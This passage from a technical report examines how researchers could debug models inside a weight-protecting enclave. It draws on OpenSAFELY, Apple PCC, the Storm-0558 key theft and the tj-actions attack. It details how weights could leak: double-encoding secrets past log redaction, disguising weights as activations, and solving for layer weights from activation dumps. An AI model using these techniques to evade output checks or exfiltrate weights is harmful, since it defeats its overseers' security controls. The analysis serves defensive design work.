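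NVIDIA's H100 GPU shows the trade-off clearly. NVIDIA lists three modes:

- CC-Off is normal operation, without confidential computing.
- CC-On activates all the protections and disables the performance counters. These count events such as memory accesses, from which an attacker might infer secret data.
- CC-DevTools runs programs the way CC-On does so that developers can measure their speed, but it turns the counters on and the security protections off.

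NVIDIA's more recent documentation doesn't offer a way to combine confidential computing with developer tools. Its *Secure AI Operations Guide* warns that firewalls in confidential-computing mode block tools such as Nsight Systems, which records GPU activity over time. *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode*, NVIDIA's guide for GPU cluster operators, lists no DevTools setting, only on, off and `ppcie`, a protected mode for servers with several linked GPUs.

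An enclave could still use CC-DevTools on the separate servers that hold only synthetic weights. Researchers would profile a slow graph there, then submit it to servers in CC-On mode. However, someone could load real weights onto a GPU in the wrong mode, by mistake or on purpose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a key service that could help prevent this by releasing decryption keys only to an environment that passes attestation. If the attestation includes the debug mode, the service can withhold the keys from any environment whose GPU has developer tools enabled.

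### Adapting Apple's rules for research

PCC protects users' data, and the model's answer goes back to the person who supplied that data. Apple therefore doesn't have to hide the data from the recipient and can concentrate on side outputs such as logs. A weight enclave is harder to protect in this respect, because the answer goes to a researcher who must not obtain the weights. The answer can contain the weights, so even a perfect log filter would not be enough to prevent a leak.

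PCC's approved software also serves a stable set of features. Dittmar and colleagues got responses from the same model throughout their experiments, from December 2025 to early March 2026, although Apple announced a new one in January. Researchers, by contrast, may write a new program for every experiment and change it several times before it works. For the most sensitive models, RAND's report calls for code that is specified in advance, audited and signed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite that requirement, but their design covers only inference, not training, fine-tuning or interpretability research.

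Suppose 50 researchers each submit four graphs a day and each review takes 30 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day, the work of about 13 full-time reviewers. If researchers also had to wait for a new release of the enclave's software whenever they needed another log field to diagnose a bug, a simple fix could take weeks.

A research cluster could avoid most of these delays by separating the parts that change slowly from those that change daily. The host software, log filter and record formats would follow rules like Apple's, with infrequent signed releases. Graphs, which change daily, would go through a quicker review and could use only the existing record formats. The operator would need to choose those formats well at the start. Records of shapes, error codes, peak memory, the progress of each collective and one NaN flag per layer would help with most common failures.

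Silent errors would still be hard to find. To discover that an average includes blank padding, a researcher may need to know how many tokens went into it, and the operator can't foresee every quantity a researcher might need. The researcher would have to return that count as part of the graph's ordinary output and wait for another review.

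## OpenSAFELY: code written on dummy data and outputs checked by people

OpenSAFELY's users write new code for every study, as AI researchers would in a weight enclave. They run it on patient records they can't look at, and trained people check the results before release. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford developed the platform. It runs inside the data centres of TPP and EMIS, the two main suppliers of record systems to general practitioners (GPs) in England. It covers more than 99% of the country's population, according to *OpenSAFELY*, a 2024 paper about the platform.

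### A study of care at home

In 2022, NHS England used OpenSAFELY to find out how many people its NHS @Home programme had reached with services such as home blood pressure monitoring. NHS England's *Working with a Trusted Research Environment* describes the project, which covered about 24 million patients.

The team first wrote a study definition, which is code that selects patients and extracts facts about them, and tested it on fake records. At the time, researchers had to specify what the fake values should look like, and a wrong guess could give the fake data a different format from the real data. Code that ran on the team's own machines could then fail on the server. NHS England found such problems hard to troubleshoot, even though OpenSAFELY's staff responded quickly.

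The amount of data also caused problems. The team extracted a separate group of patients for each week from April 2019 to June 2022, or about 170 groups. This made runs long, and large datasets risked exceeding the server's memory limit, which a small dummy dataset would never reach. One remedy was to extract rarely changing facts once instead of every week.

The team could see results only over a secure connection, which neither their cloud machines nor their NHS laptops could make. OpenSAFELY's co-pilots, experienced users who help new teams, looked at the results for them. Job logs are in the same secure environment, so a co-pilot presumably had to read those too.

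OpenSAFELY's query language, ehrQL, can generate dummy data from the study's code (for ten patients by default), so researchers no longer have to describe the fake values themselves. OpenSAFELY's *How to use dummy data in an ehrQL dataset definition* explains that the same command produces a dummy dataset on the researcher's computer and a real one in the secure environment.

### What a researcher sees when a job fails

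According to OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site*, the server copies each job's code into an empty directory, runs it, saves the log and the declared output files, and then deletes the directory. Intermediate files that the author didn't declare as outputs can't be inspected afterwards.

The public can see that a job failed, but not why. For one failed job from the UK Health Security Agency, OpenSAFELY's *Job request* page lists the step's name, the code version, a run time of 4 minutes 27 seconds and the message "nonzero_exit: Job exited with an error". The useful error text is in the log, which approved users read through Airlock, a viewing tool inside the secure environment.

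Some people can see more than this. OpenSAFELY's *Lots of improvements to Airlock* (2025) describes a change that gave co-pilots access to the files of every team they help. OpenSAFELY's *Developer access policy* lets core developers enter the system to investigate problems that appear only there.

| Person | What they can see after a failure |
|---|---|
| Member of the public | Step name, code version, run time and general error |
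| Collaborator without secure access | The same, plus any results already released |
| Approved researcher or co-pilot | The end of the log, and summary outputs |
| Core developer | Software logs, unreleased outputs and patient records without names |

Even approved researchers can't open files marked "highly sensitive", which may hold one row per patient. Later steps of the study can use these files as inputs. An enclave could treat activations the same way, letting a second graph analyse them without showing them to the researcher.

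A job can also finish normally without giving the researcher any output to read. OpenSAFELY's *Warn about invalid moderately_sensitive outputs* (2023) describes automatic checks that withhold a table if it is too large or has a column of patient identifiers. A table may pass the size check with ten dummy patients but fail it with millions of real ones.

### How an error message can disclose a patient

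Suppose a program looks up each patient's age band in a list that covers ages 0 to 110:

```python
band = age_band[age]
```

If one patient is 115, Python stops and writes `KeyError: 115` in the log. So few people reach that age that the number alone could identify the patient. If the study covers only people with a certain disease, the message also reveals a diagnosis.

OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* forbids researchers from running commands on real data that print rows, columns or single cells. They may use these commands on dummy data but must remove them before uploading the code. This rule wouldn't prevent the leak in the example, because the code contains no print command and Python added the value to the message automatically.

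Since December 2025, Airlock has shown only the last 10 kB of each log, usually a few hundred lines. OpenSAFELY's *Truncated viewing of log files* (2025) says the limit is meant to reduce the small risk that a researcher accidentally prints patient data. The full log stays on the server, and support staff can provide access if necessary. The limit hides rows printed early in a long run, but an error that stops the program normally appears at the end, so `KeyError: 115` would still be visible. Ten kilobytes is also enough to show 100 rows of 100 characters each.

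OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* allows logs to leave the secure environment only in exceptional cases, such as when a programmer without access needs to discuss an error. The researcher must first copy the log and delete all unnecessary data from the copy.

An enclave could be less strict about single values. One leaked line can seriously harm a patient, but one weight out of 70 billion is almost useless to a thief, who needs a large share of them.

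### Bugs that the dummy data doesn't contain

Dummy data is often cleaner than real data. OpenSAFELY's *Limitations of native ehrQL dummy data* gives the example of a dummy address table in which patients always move in before they move out, whereas real records may have the dates in the wrong order. Some dummy diagnosis codes are random numbers in a valid format, so a program that searches for a particular disease may find no dummy patients with it.

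Suppose a study's code calculates how long patients lived at each address and stops if the answer is negative. The code works on dummy data but fails on the server. The log shows which line failed, so the researcher submits a job that counts addresses with an end date before the start date. Airlock shows a count of 1,240. The researcher adds one such address to the dummy table, reproduces the failure locally, fixes the code and keeps the record as a test.

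The researcher reads the log and the count inside the secure environment, so no output checker has to approve them. Only results that leave the environment need a review.

In a June 2023 talk, Seb Bacon of the Bennett Institute was asked whether working at arm's length makes debugging harder. RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023) record his answer as "Not harder, slower", with more emphasis on testing small pieces of code. That seems right for the address bug, where the log shows the faulty line.

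Silent errors are harder to find. About one in five people have no ethnicity in their GP record, according to the Bennett Institute's *Messy Data to Meaningful Insights* (2026). A program that drops incomplete records might keep every dummy patient but lose about a fifth of the real ones without raising an error. The Bennett Institute recommends checking what share of values is missing, whether the ranges are plausible, and whether anything changes suddenly over time. Analysts can find a body mass index of 200 this way without seeing the patient's record, but only if they think to check that column.

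Practitioners who discussed hidden data in September 2023 had similar doubts. They asked whether a description of a dataset can prepare researchers for unclean or missing values, especially in complex linked databases (RSE TRE Community, *Sight unseen*, 2023).

An extreme activation is harder to reproduce than an impossible date, which anyone can type into a dummy table.

### Who checks the outputs, and what they reject

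Researchers who want to release results fill in a form that explains what each file shows and how they have protected patients' privacy. Two checkers then independently review the files and mark each one as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected.

The checkers are researchers who use the platform themselves. The Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (2023) describes a core team of a dozen checkers. They take a course on disclosure risks and on dealing with researchers whose outputs they reject, then pass an assessment with sample requests and an essay question.

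OpenSAFELY's main rule is that researchers must remove any count of seven or fewer and round the rest. *"Safe Outputs" and requesting release of files from the Level 4 Server* extends the rule to averages for such small groups, and also tells researchers to remove maximum and minimum values. In an enclave, banning maximums would rule out one of the most useful statistics for finding an overflow.

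Rounding protects against comparisons between releases. If a study reports 23 patients with a condition in May and 24 in June, the difference describes one person. Both counts become 25 when rounded to the nearest five. An attacker who submits the same graph with and without a slice of weights makes the same kind of comparison.

The most detailed workload figures come from Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023):

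| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | July 2021 to October 2022 | 447 in total, rising from under 10 to over 40 a month |
| Files per request | Same period | Median of 5; under 13 in 75% of requests |
| Time to a response | Same period | Within 2 days for 49%, within 7 days for 91% |
| Time spent per review | August to October 2022, 75 requests | Under 10 minutes for about 55%, under 30 minutes for about 95% |

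These response times run until the researcher receives an answer, which may be a request for changes, so a release that needs two rounds takes longer. The service was still about as fast in February 2025, when the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reported that checkers had handled most requests in under seven days and that most checks took less than 30 minutes.

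OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* attributes about 30% of rejections to unrounded counts, about 25% to too little explanation, and about 20% to small counts that researchers didn't remove properly. Missing underlying data and unsupported file types account for about 10% each. Many of these problems are paperwork or formatting mistakes, and software could catch some of them. Airlock now summarises each column of a table and automates some common checks, according to OpenSAFELY's *Platform news*.

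If two checkers each spend 30 minutes on a release request, 40 requests a month would take 40 hours, about a quarter of a full-time job. Checking takes this little time because most jobs never produce a release request. Job request numbers in OpenSAFELY's *Logs* had reached 26,302 by June 16, 2026. If those numbers run consecutively and every job request had needed two ten-minute reviews, the reviews would have taken about 8,800 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

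### Applying output checks to model weights

A checker can usually tell by looking at a table whether it endangers a patient's privacy. If a cell contains a 3, it describes three people, whatever the table's author intended. Checkers can't recognize leaked weights this way, because a slice of a weight matrix looks like any other array of floating-point numbers. A hostile author could also scale or shuffle the stolen weights to make them look even more like activations.

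Minimum group sizes don't protect model weights the way they protect patients. Each patient contributes only a thousandth of an average over 1,000 patients, but the model uses the same weights for every prompt. If a hostile graph adds a slice of weights to each prompt's activation, an average over 1,000 prompts still contains the whole slice, and the variation between prompts has mostly cancelled out.

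Rounding also protects weights less well than it protects patient data. It can hide one patient completely, but a thief could still use a rounded copy of the weights, since developers often run models with weights rounded to four bits.

Checking the output's size against the request form would work better. If a researcher asks for one NaN flag per layer of an 80-layer model, the output should be 80 bits long, and a 16 kB file is clearly wrong. A program can compare the sizes without interpreting the numbers. This check won't stop someone from hiding weights in the 80 bits, but it prevents a small debugging request from turning into a large dump.

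OpenSAFELY's checkers also ask for the data behind each figure. The equivalent for an enclave is the compiled graph, which shows whether an output comes from activations or directly from a weight matrix. Human review is therefore still useful, but the reviewers have to read code, and ten minutes may not be enough.

The practice most worth copying is letting researchers read debug output inside the secure environment. An enclave operator could provide a room where researchers view the last 10 kB of a log on a screen but can't download it. This would give them more than an interface that returns only tensors, but wouldn't require a debugger or any contact with a running job. A researcher could still memorise or photograph the screen, so the operator would need to ban cameras and limit how much each person can view. Even if a thief copied every byte shown, they would need 14 million logs to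 take the 140 GB example model.

OpenSAFELY also keeps a public list of jobs with links to their code. A developer would want to keep such a list private, but its security staff could use it to look for patterns across jobs. For example, they could spot a series of graphs that returns a whole matrix ten rows at a time, even though each graph may look like ordinary debugging on its own.

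## Two incidents in which debug output exposed secrets

OpenSAFELY limits what people can see in logs because a program might print a patient's data by accident. Secrets appeared in debug output in two security incidents, though one case is only a hypothesis. In 2023, Microsoft reported that spies had probably taken a cryptographic key from a crash dump, a file that records a program's memory when it fails. Six months later, the company corrected part of that account. In 2025, attackers altered a popular tool for building software so that it printed passwords and keys in job logs. Neither incident involved model weights, but both involved output that engineers normally use to fix failed jobs.

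### Microsoft's first account of the stolen key

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that investigates major incidents, links the group to China.

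The intruders had a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's servers used to sign tokens, which are short pieces of data that prove a user has logged in. With the key, they could create valid tokens for other people's accounts. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for business email too.

Microsoft kept its signing systems in an isolated network where staff couldn't use email or browse the web. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explained how the key had probably got out:

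1. In April 2021, a signing system crashed and produced a crash dump.
2. Microsoft's software removes sensitive data from dumps, but a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of events) left the key in this one.
3. The systems that should have detected a key in the dump missed it.
4. Staff believed the dump contained no keys and moved it to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet.
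5. Credential scanning, which searches files for keys and passwords, missed it as well.
6. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer with access to that environment.

The company no longer had logs that could show the theft, so it called this only the most probable explanation. According to TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*, a spokesperson added that the intruders had used token-stealing malware to take over the engineer's account.

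### The correction and what remains established

On March 12, 2024, Microsoft corrected the post to say that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The race condition affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump could contain the key, and the correction gives no other reason why redaction would have failed. The original post had described moving the dump as consistent with standard debugging, but Microsoft explained in the correction that its rules at the time hadn't prohibited the move, so it could have happened.

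According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft realised soon after publishing the post that it was inaccurate. Microsoft told the Board this in November 2023, but corrected the post only after repeated questions. Microsoft's investigators had considered 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it and an adversary with a quantum computer. The Board reports that Microsoft no longer considered the crash dump more probable than other explanations.

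Microsoft's correction still includes a leading hypothesis that operational errors let key material out and the intruders reached it in a debugging environment. This hypothesis doesn't mention the crash dump, so it can be true even if the dump never contained the key.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Storm-0558 used a key created in 2016 to forge tokens | Established |
| It entered Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account in 2021 | Established, according to Microsoft |
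| A signing system crashed in April 2021 | Reported by Microsoft and not withdrawn |
| A crash dump could have left the secure environment | Possible under the rules at the time |
| A crash dump contained the key | Hypothesis; Microsoft has found no such dump |
| Redaction and scanning missed the key | Hypothesis, though Microsoft has found limitations in its scanning |
| Storm-0558 took the key from the debugging environment | Hypothesis; no logs show it |

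The case therefore shows how hard it is to explain a theft without records, not that crash dumps commonly leak secrets. The Board recommends that cloud companies log all access to systems that hold such keys, and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. An enclave operator would need similar records for debug output, showing who created each dump, how large it was, where it went and who opened it.

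### A build tool that printed credentials

The second incident is much better documented. GitHub Actions is a service that runs programmers' scripts, called workflows, on temporary machines called runners. A workflow might test a program after each change or publish a new version. Workflows often use ready-made components, called actions, and may need secrets, such as a password for the site where they publish.

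One such action, `tj-actions/changed-files`, lists the files that a change affects. More than 23,000 repositories (project folders on GitHub) used it, according to *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025), a report from StepSecurity, the company that discovered the attack.

On March 14, 2025, attackers used a stolen access token to replace the action's code. Workflows usually refer to an action by a version tag, such as `v45`, which its maintainers can move to a different version of the code. The attackers moved the tags to their own version, so projects ran the malicious code without changing anything. The code downloaded a script that read the memory of the program running the workflow, searched it for values marked as secret, encoded them and printed them in the log.

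Anyone could read the logs of a public repository. Sharma found no evidence that the code also sent the secrets to another machine. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists cloud access keys, GitHub tokens and private RSA keys among the secrets at risk. It advises users to replace any exposed secrets immediately.

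StepSecurity's monitoring tool detected the attack because the runner contacted an unexpected internet address to download the script. If the attackers had included the whole script in the action, that warning would not have appeared, because printing to the log is normal behaviour. GitHub removed the action about 22 hours after the attack began.

In *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, Gil, Hahami and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks traced the attack back through two other projects. They found that the attackers first stole a token from SpotBugs, a tool that finds bugs in Java code. That token let them alter an action belonging to reviewdog. A tj-actions workflow used that action indirectly, which exposed the token the attackers needed.

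The attackers had first targeted the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, which said the attack did no damage. Gil and colleagues couldn't explain why the attackers then launched a much larger and more visible attack, or why they printed the secrets in logs.

### How many repositories leaked secrets

SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Endor Labs found 218 repositories that leaked secrets, or about 1% of the 23,000 that used the action. According to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*, the firm found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action, of which 614 ran it during the attack.

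Another security company, GitGuardian, analysed public logs and counted workflows instead. It started with 14,000 repositories whose recent changes mentioned the action. In those repositories, 1,104 workflows ran during the attack and 276 showed signs of exploitation, although 15 of the affected runs had no secrets to leak. GitGuardian couldn't check another 256 runs because their owners had deleted the logs, so the number of exploited workflows may be higher.

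Some users were safe because they had pinned the action, meaning their workflow named an exact version of the code by its hash instead of a tag. Only 30% of the changes that GitGuardian examined pinned it. Other users were safe because they didn't run the action during the incident.

Most of the exposed secrets were also short-lived. Of the 603 that GitGuardian found, 466 were temporary GitHub tokens that expire when the job ends or within 24 hours. By the time the company tested the secrets, it could confirm that only 1% still worked.

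A signed compiled graph resembles a pinned action because any change to the graph invalidates its signature. But other programs also handle the weights. An altered compiler could add an operation that copies weights into a log, even if the researcher's graph is harmless. The enclave's signatures therefore need to cover exact versions of the compiler, the logging software and everything they depend on.

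Security tools need the same protection. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* describes a later attack on an action that scans software for vulnerabilities. The attackers pointed 76 of its 77 version tags to code that stole credentials. In an enclave, the program that filters debug output would be an obvious target because it reads all of that output before release.

### Why redaction and scanning miss secrets

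GitHub normally hides secrets that appear in workflow logs. According to an older version of its documentation, the filter looks for exact copies and common encodings such as Base64, which represents data using letters, digits and a few symbols. The attackers encoded the secrets in Base64 twice. For example, encoding the word `key` once gives `a2V5`, and encoding it again gives `YTJWNQ==`. A filter that looked only for `key` and `a2V5` would miss `YTJWNQ==`. This probably explains why the stolen credentials remained readable, although none of the reports on the attack tested the filter.

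GitHub warns that its redaction isn't guaranteed, because a secret can be transformed in many ways. The filter also covers only the secrets used in the current job, so it may miss a credential that a program obtained somewhere else and printed.

If Microsoft's original account is right, redaction and scanning failed by accident, while everyone was trying to keep the key secret. In the GitHub case, attackers deliberately wrote secrets to a log that the workflow was allowed to use, encoded so that the filter didn't hide them. Better scanning could prevent many accidents like Microsoft's, but an attacker can keep changing the encoding.

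Weights are harder to recognise than most credentials. A scanner can search for GitHub's temporary tokens by their `ghs_` prefix, but a weight matrix has no such label. An enclave could compare outputs with the weights themselves, for example by indexing every run of eight consecutive weights (16 bytes) and searching each output for matches. That would probably catch a crash file containing an unmodified piece of a weight matrix.

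A content scanner would not catch weights that a hostile graph had scaled, or disguised by adding random-looking numbers that the graph's author could reproduce and subtract later. The attackers at SpotBugs similarly encrypted the stolen secrets before saving them as an ordinary output file. Only they could decrypt the file, so no content scanner could have found the credentials.

A filter of this kind would still help prevent accidental leaks, but only graph review and small, fixed output formats would limit what a hostile graph could leak.

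### How stealing weights differs from stealing keys

The secret number in a 2,048-bit RSA key, a common type, takes up 256 bytes, which is enough space for only 128 of the example model's 70 billion weights. A single log line can therefore expose a complete key that a reader can use immediately, while a line of weights is almost useless by itself.

| | Signing key or password | Weights of the 70B model |
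|---|---|---|
| Size | Often a few hundred bytes | 140 GB |
| Value of a small leak | Can give immediate access | Very little unless combined with many others |
| Can the owner cancel a stolen copy? | Yes | No |
| Where a thief uses it | On systems that accept the key | On any suitable hardware |

Encoding data in Base64 increases its size by a third, so encoding a 140 GB model twice would produce about 249 GB of text. This makes a text log a poor way to steal a whole model. A cap on outbound data could make such a theft impractical, but it would hardly help protect a key.

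Crash dumps are more dangerous because they can be very large. Microsoft suspected that staff had moved its own dump to an ordinary debugging server. If staff did the same with full dumps from two 80 GB accelerators, a thief who reached that server might get all the weights at once.

Small leaks of weights can also add up in a way that leaks of keys usually don't. The Board recommends replacing signing keys frequently, for example every month, so that a stolen key soon stops working. A model's weights may stay the same for much longer, so fragments leaked in January and June could still be combined. An operator who deletes output records after 30 days would not see how much had leaked in total.

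Recovering from the theft of weights is also much harder than recovering from the theft of a key. Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in June 2023, and Storm-0558 almost immediately tried to get back into the mailboxes by phishing. Because Microsoft's own systems no longer used the key, investigators could treat any further use of it as an attack and trace the group's activity. A developer can't cancel a stolen copy of its weights, and a thief can run them on private hardware without contacting the developer. The developer therefore has to detect the theft before or while the weights leave.

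Microsoft's standard debugging process now prohibits staff from removing crash dump material from the production environment. The same rule would suit an enclave well. The enclave's own staff could investigate dumps inside it and send the researcher only a short error record. After fixing the bug, they could delete the dump to limit what an intruder might find, but keep a record of its size and everyone who opened it.

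## Activation dumps: recovering a layer from its inputs and outputs

A crash dump can contain the weights themselves, while an activation dump contains only values that passed through the model. But if those values include a weight matrix's inputs and outputs, anyone who has the dump can calculate the matrix using ordinary algebra, even if a researcher requested the dump only to find a bug.

### Solving for the weights

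A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. If X holds the recorded inputs, one row per token, and Y holds the matching outputs, then

Y = XW.

Suppose W has two inputs and two outputs, and a dump covers two tokens:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (1, 2) | (0, 7) |
| Token 2 | (3, 1) | (5, 6) |

Let a and b be the weights that produce the first output. The two tokens give a + 2b = 0 and 3a + b = 5, so a = 2 and b = −1. For the second output, with weights c and d, the equations are c + 2d = 7 and 3c + d = 6, so c = 1 and d = 3. Each output's weights form a column of W, so the rows of W are (2, 1) and (−1, 3).

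If the second token's input had been (2, 4), twice the first, its output would have been (0, 14), also twice the first, and the equation 2a + 4b = 0 would have added no information. The weights a = 2 and b = −1 would fit, but so would a = 4 and b = −2. The rank condition for recovering W is that X must have as many independent rows as W has inputs. Rows are independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The number of outputs doesn't matter, because each output has its own equations, which all use the same inputs.

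Computers round their results, so with more tokens than necessary the equations won't agree exactly. Least squares finds the matrix that makes the total squared difference between XW and Y as small as possible:

Ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

The inverse exists only if X meets the rank condition.

*SLIP-SEC* (2025) addresses this attack in its proposed protocol for splitting a model between two parties. The paper starts from an insecure version in which one party sees enough inputs and outputs to solve for each layer's weights.

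### One matrix of the 70B model

In each layer of the example model, two feed-forward matrices, the gate projection and the up-projection, each expand 8,192 values to 28,672. The model applies a nonlinear function to the gate projection's output and multiplies the result by the up-projection's output. A third matrix, the down-projection, reduces the product back to 8,192 values.

| | Up-projection | Down-projection |
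|---|---|---|
| Weights | 235 million (470 MB) | 235 million (470 MB) |
| Fewest tokens that can determine it | 8,192 | 28,672 |
| Inputs for those tokens | 134 MB | 1.64 GB |
| Outputs for those tokens | 470 MB | 470 MB |
| Total | 604 MB | 2.11 GB |

Seventeen prompts of 500 tokens are enough to recover the up-projection. The gate projection has the same inputs, so a thief needs only another 470 MB of outputs to solve for it too. With both matrices, the thief can calculate the down-projection's inputs, so the dump doesn't need to include them.

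In both columns, the outputs are exactly as large as the matrix. A dump of B bits can take at most 2ᴮ different values, so it can't single out one model from more than 2ᴮ possibilities. A thief who knows nothing about the weights beforehand therefore needs a dump with at least as many bits as the weights contain, whatever algebra they use to recover them. That minimum is lower if the weights compress, which trained weights may do a little, or if the thief accepts a rounded copy. At four bits per weight, a copy of the up-projection takes only 117 MB.

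Recovery from activations therefore saves a hostile author almost no bandwidth. A graph that returns the matrix directly also outputs 470 MB, and copying the whole model still takes about 140 GB. An outbound limit strict enough to stop a direct copy will also stop this method.

An ordinary debugging dump can be large enough for a thief to recover a layer's weights. For example, a researcher looking for an overflow in layer 31 might save the up-projection's inputs and outputs for 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens. That dump would take up 36.9 GB and cover 61 times as many tokens as a thief needs. A reviewer who checks only for weights would approve the graph because it never returns one.

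The inputs and outputs may also come from different jobs. If one researcher saves the inputs in March and another saves the outputs for the same prompts in May, a thief with access to both files can match them up. A reviewer would notice this only by comparing each request with earlier ones.

### Too few tokens, or tokens that are too similar

A dump with fewer than 8,192 tokens determines only part of the up-projection. A single 500-token prompt provides at most 500 independent inputs, so it shows how the matrix acts in at most 500 of 8,192 directions, or about 6%. The matrix could act differently in the remaining directions without changing the dump.

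More tokens don't help if their activations all lie in the same few directions. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) gives an extreme example, a toy network whose 64-value inputs vary in only eight directions. This makes 1,792 of the first matrix's 2,048 weights (87.5%) impossible to determine, because changing them doesn't affect any output the network can produce.

A thief may not need those weights. If a dump covers only short English statements, the recovered matrix should work on similar statements but could fail on code, which may produce activations in other directions. A dump from varied prompts is therefore more dangerous than an equally large one from similar prompts.

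Inputs that are almost the same magnify rounding errors. In the two-by-two example, suppose the inputs are (1, 2) and (1.01, 2). The layer's first output should be 0 for the first input and 0.02 for the second. If the computer stores 0.02 as 0.03, an error of 0.01, the equations give a = 3 and b = −1.5 instead of 2 and −1, so a is off by 1.

The condition number of X is the ratio between the largest and smallest amounts by which X stretches a vector of length 1. When it is large, some directions are barely present in the inputs, so the weights that act on them are hard to estimate.

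Extra tokens reduce the effect of rounding. If the inputs were independent random numbers, the typical error of a recovered weight, relative to the typical weight, would be about

r × √(d / (n − d − 1)),

where r is the relative error of the outputs, d the number of inputs and n the number of tokens. bfloat16 rounds by at most 0.4%. With 16,384 tokens, twice the minimum, the weights would be about as accurate as the outputs. With 131,072 tokens, their error would be about a quarter as large. At exactly 8,192 tokens, small errors could ruin the result, so 604 MB is a theoretical minimum and a practical attack would need more. Rounding the dump more coarsely makes the attack harder, but a thief can compensate with more data: once n is much larger than d, four times as many tokens halve the error.

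Real activations are less varied than independent random numbers, so experiments are a better guide. The closest experiment is in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack on a type of encrypted service where the server hides the weights from the user and the user hides the prompt from the server. Nonlinear functions are slow to compute under encryption, so some of these services send the activations to the user's machine and compute the functions there. To protect the weights, the server randomly shuffles the values in each activation.

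Li and colleagues undid the shuffling by sending the same prompt many times. The encrypted arithmetic makes only tiny random errors, so the activations were almost identical each time, and they could match each value with the closest one from another run. They then solved the linear equations. The recovered matrices had their rows and columns in an unknown order, but they worked as well as correctly ordered ones because the order was consistent from layer to layer.

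Nearly identical inputs made the condition number enormous. The attackers collected 16 times as many activations as the widest matrix had inputs, and ignored directions in which the inputs varied less than a ten-millionth as much as they did in the direction of greatest variation. Collecting the activations took 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million weights, and about 49,000 for GPT-2. Either attack would have cost less than a dollar at commercial prices.

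| Perplexity (lower is better) | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Stolen copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Stolen copy after fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The copies at first had noticeably higher perplexity than the originals, meaning they predicted text less well. Fine-tuning for at most six minutes removed nearly all of the difference, so a thief doesn't need to recover the weights exactly.

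Errors were generally larger for matrices with more inputs, and Li and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as models grow. They tested nothing close in size to the 70B model. But a dump from varied prompts should give a thief better equations than a dump from one prompt repeated thousands of times. In some of their tests, lower numerical precision made the recovered weights more accurate, because the larger random errors made the inputs more varied.

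Disguising activations by changing their coordinates over time can also fail. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) applies this method to collaborative training so that pieces of the model taken at different times don't fit together. An attacker who sees activations for the same inputs before and after a change may be able to recover the change with least squares. The paper describes this attack as impractical in its own setting because it requires identical inputs at both times, but researchers debugging in an enclave would often rerun the same prompts.

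### Dumps taken only between blocks

A researcher may need only the activations between blocks, where each block is a complete layer containing attention, normalisation and a feed-forward part. No single matrix maps a block's inputs to its outputs, because normalisation rescales each activation, attention mixes information from different tokens, and the feed-forward part applies a nonlinear function. Fitting a matrix to these activations by least squares gives only a linear approximation of the block.

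Curved functions don't make recovery impossible, however. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, recovered weight directions from small image-recognition models. They attacked feed-forward parts of the form

g(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where φ is a smooth curve. The attacker can choose any x and see g(x), but can't see the values between the two matrices.

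The attack measures the output's curvature by computing g(x + h) + g(x − h) − 2g(x) for a small step h, which cancels everything linear. Each hidden neuron curves the output only along the direction of its own weights w, so its contribution to the curvature is a multiple of the matrix wwᵀ. Different outputs mix these contributions in different proportions. An optimisation program can compare 16 such mixtures to separate the contributions and recover the directions.

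With 8,193 queries, the average alignment (1 is a perfect match) between recovered and true directions was 0.919 or 0.940, depending on the curve. Hasan and Vassilev then kept those directions fixed and trained the remaining weights. When they put the copied part into the original model, the modified model's predictions matched the original's on more than 92% of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise made the attack much less accurate at first. Adjusting the step size restored the alignment to 0.919 with rounding and 0.908 with noise.

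The procedure takes 2d² + 1 queries, where d is the number of inputs, which was manageable because d was 64. For the 70B model's 8,192 inputs, it would take 134 million queries and return 2.2 TB of outputs, about 1,600 times the size of one layer's feed-forward weights. The attack would also need to be modified for that model's gated design. Attention is a further obstacle, although *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical setting that queries can reveal attention weights.

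The attack also requires many inputs that are each a small step away from the same point, which ordinary prompts wouldn't supply. If the graph's author is honest, dumps taken between blocks are therefore much safer than dumps taken on both sides of a matrix. A hostile author could create the right inputs inside a graph, but could return the weights directly far more easily.

### What API outputs revealed about the final layer

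In 2024, researchers used the same linear structure to extract part of a commercial language model through its public interface. A language model's final matrix turns the last activation into logits, one score for each possible next token. An attacker with only ordinary user access doesn't see that activation, so they have Y but not X.

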